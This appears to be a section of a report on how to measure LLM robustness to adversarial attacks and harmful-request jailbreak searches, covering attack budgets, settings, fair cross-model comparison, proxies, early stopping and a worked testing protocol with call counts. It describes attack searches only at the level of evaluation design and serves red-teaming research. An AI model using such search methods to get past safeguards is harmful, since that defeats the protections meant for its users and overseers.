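### Budgets, settings and realistic tasks

Some of the most detailed criticism of current practice comes from research on harmful requests, where testers also report attack success rates (ASRs) and face many of the same measurement problems. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines these evaluations stage by stage, from choosing prompts to judging replies.

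They object that most papers report a method's ASR at a single setting, usually the one that gives the highest rate with the resources available. They recommend comparing methods at equal budgets or equal success rates. Budgets matter just as much when comparing models. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, one of which had extra safety training. Under one method, the ordinary version was more robust at low budgets and the safety-trained version was more robust at high ones. Testing at only one budget would not have revealed this reversal.

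Small technical choices can also change the result. When Beyer and colleagues ran one method on Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on the hidden formatting around the user's message, the tokens the search could use, and the numerical precision of the model's parameters. Leaving out the system message, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, lowered it to 47%. Some of the smaller differences may be chance, since test sets in this field usually have only 100 to 500 prompts. If 75 of 150 attempts succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%. Still, another team can't repeat a test unless the tester publishes the exact model version, the full prompt and all of these settings.

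Beyer and colleagues also criticise testing at a temperature of 0. That setting makes results easy to reproduce, but deployed chatbots usually run at a higher temperature, so the test may miss failures that users would meet. Testing at the deployed temperature brings back chance errors, so the tester also has to run the unaltered inputs repeatedly.

Repeating items is expensive on a large benchmark. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives the example of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each, where running every item five times takes a million calls per model.

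To check the accuracy of automatic judges, Beyer and colleagues recommend that people review a small sample of outputs, such as 100, for each new method. A sample of 100 is too small to detect fine differences. If 80 outputs pass, the share that would pass overall is somewhere between about 72% and 88%. But it is large enough to show whether half of a method's successes were invalid, which nobody knows for PromptAttack.

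They also complain that the prompts are too uniform: short, in English, and limited to a single exchange. The GLUE tasks have much the same limits. A company that uses a model to read refund requests learns little from the model's score on film reviews. It could collect 500 emails for which staff have already recorded the amount requested, then change the spelling and wording but not the numbers. The answer key would stay the same, and a checker would only need to confirm that each altered email still asks for the recorded amount.

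Larger and more realistic tests cost more, and Beyer and colleagues accept that small ones let researchers try ideas quickly and that 50 examples are enough when the effect is large. Fifty examples can easily distinguish a model that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 60% of the time, but they can't distinguish 25% from 30%.

### Fitting the test to each model and keeping it fair

Two important requirements conflict. Samples fitted to a particular model find more of its failures, but identical samples make models easier to compare. For example, Formento and colleagues' confidence-based search fooled Llama 3 8B far more often than PromptAttack's word substitutions did. But if a tester runs such a search on two models, each is tested on different sentences, and the model with the lower attack success rate may simply have been given less effective ones.

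Ordinary benchmarks have a similar problem when a tester chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that such tests take each model along a different path, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce. They recommend keeping a complete log of the path.

A tester can partly resolve the conflict by using the same search procedure for every target while letting the altered sentences differ. Every search starts from the same source sentences. The same separate model writes the alterations, with the same instructions and number of attempts, and receives the target's answer after each attempt. The same filter and human reviewers then check the results. Each target gets alterations fitted to its own mistakes, and a target that writes badly doesn't get an easier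 test, because it doesn't write the alterations itself.

If each model got the same budget in FLOPs, a 70-billion-parameter model would get about a tenth as many attempts as a 7-billion-parameter one, and might look more robust only because it is larger. FLOPs are a sensible unit for measuring how much compute a deliberate attacker would need. An equal number of attempts is fairer for comparing which model makes more mistakes on altered text, and the tester can report the FLOPs as well.

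Robust accuracy over all the source sentences is better than attack success rate (ASR) for comparing models, because its denominator is the same for every model. It also lets testers compare two models sentence by sentence, which keeps part of the statistical advantage of a fixed set.

Using the same procedure on every model doesn't guarantee that each is tested equally hard. A search that relies on a model's stated confidence will do badly against a model whose confidence ratings are meaningless, even if that model is fragile. A standard procedure also leaves out the hand-tuning that Tramèr and colleagues found necessary.

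Exchanging samples between models can make the comparison fairer. Suppose a tester searches against four models, saves every valid sentence that fools one of them, and gives the whole collection to all four. If each search produces 100 sentences, every model answers 400, and the exchange takes only 1,600 calls. The tester then counts a source sentence as a failure for a model if any saved version fools it. This compares the models on the same sentences, including some found by searching against each model. Unlike AdvGLUE's transfer check, this method keeps sentences that fool only one model.

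Other teams can also reuse the collection as a fixed set. It gives a less fair comparison for a fifth model added later, because none of the sentences come from a search against that model. To make the comparison fair again, the tester has to search against the fifth model and run the new sentences on the original four.

### Cheap proxies

A proxy is a quick measurement that predicts the result of a slow search. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested proxies on 33 small open models, again with harmful requests. Their full search combined six methods that tried 727 versions of each request. It took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one data-centre GPU, or six days per model for 300 requests. The fastest proxy, which sent each request unaltered and counted how often the model complied, took about a second per request, or five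 minutes for all 300.

The proxy ranked models from different families in nearly the same order as the full search. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement, was 0.83, which means both methods ordered roughly 11 out of every 12 pairs of models the same way.

The proxy was much worse at predicting the ASR itself. Unaltered requests succeeded less than 5% of the time except on the weakest models, so tiny differences in the proxy corresponded to large differences in the full search. The researchers' summary also reports a linear correlation of 0.87, but this must belong to another proxy they tried, because they describe the linear fit for unaltered requests across model families as poor. Even for ranking, a tester needs more than 50 requests, since a fairly robust model will often score exactly zero on fewer. The models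 also ranged from almost defenceless to specially hardened, and such a varied group is easier to rank than close competitors.

For wrong answers to harmless inputs, the natural proxy would be the error rate under random typos. Nobody seems to have compared this rate with the results of a compute-intensive adversarial search across many models. *DecodingTrust* hints that the two may rank models the same way, since GPT-3.5 lost more points than GPT-4 on both common misspellings and AdvGLUE's film-review items. But two models are very little evidence, and the small losses on misspellings don't indicate how large the losses on AdvGLUE would be.

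A proxy is therefore most useful for deciding which models to search more thoroughly. A developer with 20 candidate versions of a model could use it to choose three, then run a full search against those. If the full search ranks the three differently than the proxy did, the developer knows not to rely on the proxy for close decisions.

### Smaller sets of items

A tester can also save money by using fewer items. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) reports that 100 carefully chosen items per benchmark are enough to estimate a language model's score to within about two percentage points on average. The researchers chose the items using the answers of models they had already tested. If models tend to get two items either both right or both wrong, one item can stand for both. The researchers also used item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and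 each test-taker's ability at the same time.

A hundred random items would typically give an average error of three to four points, so careful selection removes up to half of that error. However, many of the strongest selection methods need item-by-item results from hundreds or thousands of models, according to *Zipbench* (2026). To reduce this requirement, *Zipbench* proposes testing six real models and generating artificial results for others.

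These methods also work worst on the models testers most want to know about, those better than any earlier model. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method 50 items per new model. When the new models resembled the old ones, one simple method did better than most of the others. It chose items at random and used the old models' results to learn how scores on those items relate to full scores, which cut the average error by 37% compared with averaging the 50 answers. When the new models were better than all the old ones, most methods, including this one, no longer beat the simple average. One method, which corrects its predictions with the new model's actual answers, still helped, but only modestly.

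Random items have a weakness that *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) analyses. Let $E_m$ be the difference between model $m$'s score on the subset and its score on the full benchmark, and let $\bar{E}$ be the average of these differences across models. Then

$$E_m = \bar{E} + (E_m - \bar{E})$$

The shared part, $\bar{E}$, arises because a random subset may be easier or harder than the whole benchmark. It moves every model's score by the same amount, so only the remainder can change their order. A single random subset, used for every model, may therefore rank models fairly well even when all their scores are several points too high.

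It is unclear whether any of this holds for adversarial items, and there are reasons to doubt it. Choosing items by how earlier models answered them repeats the mistake behind AdvGLUE's transfer check, because items that were uninformative about old models may expose a weakness in a new one. An adaptive test also produces new sentences for each target, so earlier models have never answered them. Finally, the method would save the most on running a fixed set of altered sentences, which already takes little compute.

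A tester can safely shorten the list of source sentences by taking a random sample, balanced across tasks and identical for every model. This reduces the work of the search proportionally and doesn't depend on how older models behaved. Ling and colleagues add that if the remaining items can't reliably separate two models, the tester should leave the comparison unresolved.

### Searching on a smaller model first

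Part of a search for adversarial examples can run on a small model. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) describes one such method and applies it to Polish. The researchers train a small model on the task, use it to rank the words in each text by importance, alter the most important words, and give the altered texts to large language models. Ranking the words this way requires no queries to the target models. The method is useful for languages with few robustness tests, but it still produces a fixed test set built against a surrogate.

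A tester who wants to search against the target can first try the samples that fooled the small model, then search further only on the items where those samples fail. If they fool the target on 25% of the items, the full search is needed only for the other 75%, which saves at most a quarter of the computation. The saving is probably smaller, because samples are most likely to transfer on easy items, where a direct search would have succeeded quickly anyway.

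In Ehghaghi and colleagues' transfer experiment, only 15% of the attacks found on a surrogate model worked on the target. It is unclear which surrogate they used, because their results name the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but their description of the experiment names an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. If it was Tulu 3, the surrogate was about the same size as the target, and the experiment provides little evidence about the value of small surrogates.

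A head start can also make a comparison unfair. For example, samples from a small Llama model may help the search more against a large Llama model than against a model from another family. Using surrogates from several families and counting their samples towards the same limit on attempts reduces this problem.

### Stopping early

Many tests continue long after the answer is clear. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the results after each batch of items and stopping when they are good enough for the decision at hand. The tester might stop once the score is precise enough, one model is clearly better than another, or a model has clearly passed or failed a threshold.

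Checking results repeatedly raises the risk of finding a false difference. A tester who looks five times, and stops as soon as a difference reaches the usual 5% significance level, will find a false one about 14% of the time. Arviv and colleagues avoid this with a method from clinical trials, in which the tester decides in advance how many times to look and uses a stricter threshold each time. With five looks, a threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall risk at 5%.

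Suppose a tester plans to use 450 items in five batches of 90 and wants to know only whether a model's ASR is above 10%. In the first batch, 23 alterations succeed, an ASR of 26%. Even with the stricter threshold, the plausible range is about 14% to 37%, so the tester can stop with 360 items unused. If the question were whether this model is more robust than one with an ASR of 22%, even all 450 items might not be enough. Early stopping saves the least when two models are close, as Ling and colleagues point out.

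Arviv and colleagues tried their method on published results for 206 models that process both images and text. Stopping when the margin of error reached 2.5 points cut the cost by 80%, but those results cover 31 benchmarks, which left a lot of room for savings. At an ASR of 25%, a margin of 2.5 points takes about 1,150 items, so a test with only 450 would never reach the stopping point.

### A protocol with numbers

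Here is one way to combine the requirements. The tester begins with 500 source items from a task that people use the target model for, such as reading refund requests. The model runs at its deployed temperature and answers 450 of them correctly. For each of the 450, the tester then does two things:

1. Ask the model about the unaltered item nine more times, and record whether any answer is wrong. This takes 450 × 9 = 4,050 calls.
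2. Have a separate writing model produce nine altered versions, one at a time, and test each on the target. The writer sees the target's answer before it writes the next version. Each version takes one call to write and one to test, so this takes 450 × 9 × 2 = 8,100 calls.

The total is 12,150 calls, plus the 500 that identified the 450 items. The writer produces all nine versions even if an early one succeeds, because people may later judge it invalid. Any version the fidelity filter discards still uses up an attempt.

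| Step | Calls | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the originals | 500 | 450 of 500 correct |
| Repeat the correct originals nine times | 4,050 | 27 of 450 wrong at least once (6%) |
| Write and test nine versions | 8,100 | 113 of 450 wrong at least once (25%) |
| Human check of 60 successes | none | 48 of 60 valid (80%) |

With $n$ items, the usual 95% margin of error for an ASR of $p$ is

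$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{450}} \approx 0.04$$

The ASR is therefore 25%, give or take 4 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many items, or 1,800 items and 48,600 calls.

Next, the tester draws 60 of the 113 successes at random. Where several versions of an item succeeded, people read the one closest to the original. Five readers label each text without knowing how the model answered, and a text passes if at least four choose the original label. That makes 300 judgements, which take about 75 minutes of work at 15 seconds each. In this example 48 texts pass, so the share of valid successes is 80%, and

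$$\text{corrected ASR} = 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.20$$

The margin is still about 4 points, including the small added uncertainty from checking 60 successes instead of all 113. The correction may be slightly too large, because an item that fails the check could have another successful version that is valid.

Using a language model as a judge can give a more precise estimate from the same 60 human checks. Ling and colleagues describe methods in which the judge labels every text, people label a small random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample is used to correct the judge's total. Suppose the judge accepts 95 of the 113 successes, or 84%. On the 60 texts that people also read, the judge accepts 52 and the readers accept 48, so the judge is too lenient by about 7 percentage points. Subtracting this gives a corrected share of 77%. If the judge usually agrees with the readers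 about individual texts, this estimate is more precise than one from the human sample alone. If it doesn't, the tester gains little, but the correction still prevents the judge's leniency from inflating the result.

Some errors still occur by chance. Repeating the original items produced at least one wrong answer on 6% of them, compared with 20% after valid alterations, so the alterations account for roughly 14 percentage points. This is a cautious estimate because each original item had nine opportunities to fail by chance, while some altered versions were discarded or invalid, leaving fewer opportunities.

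The whole protocol requires little computation. If the target and the writer both have 70 billion parameters, and the writer's prompts average 400 tokens because they include earlier attempts, the computation takes about 15 minutes at the GPU speed assumed in the earlier cost estimates. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning per call, it takes nearly three hours. Real times would be longer, but for a model that answers without reasoning, the human check could easily take longer than the computation.

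To compare two models, the tester runs the protocol on both with the same 500 source items, the same writer and the same readers. If the tester treats the results as independent, ASRs near 25% have to differ by about 6 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models item by item can reduce the required difference.

The corrected 20% is still a lower bound on the model's vulnerability to permitted alterations, because a tenth version might succeed where nine failed. The tester can get some idea of how many failures the test missed by plotting the ASR after one, three, six and nine attempts. If the curve is still climbing steeply at nine, more attempts would probably find many more failures. A flat curve is less informative, since it may mean only that this writer has run out of ideas.

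The 4-point margin covers only chance differences in which source items the tester chose, not the choice of writer, prompt or readers. A better writer might reach 35% on the same items, far outside the margin, so a second run with a different writer may reveal more than another thousand items would.

A test of this size also can't reliably detect rare failures. Even if the writer fooled the model on none of the 450 items, the true ASR for this search could be as high as about 0.7%.
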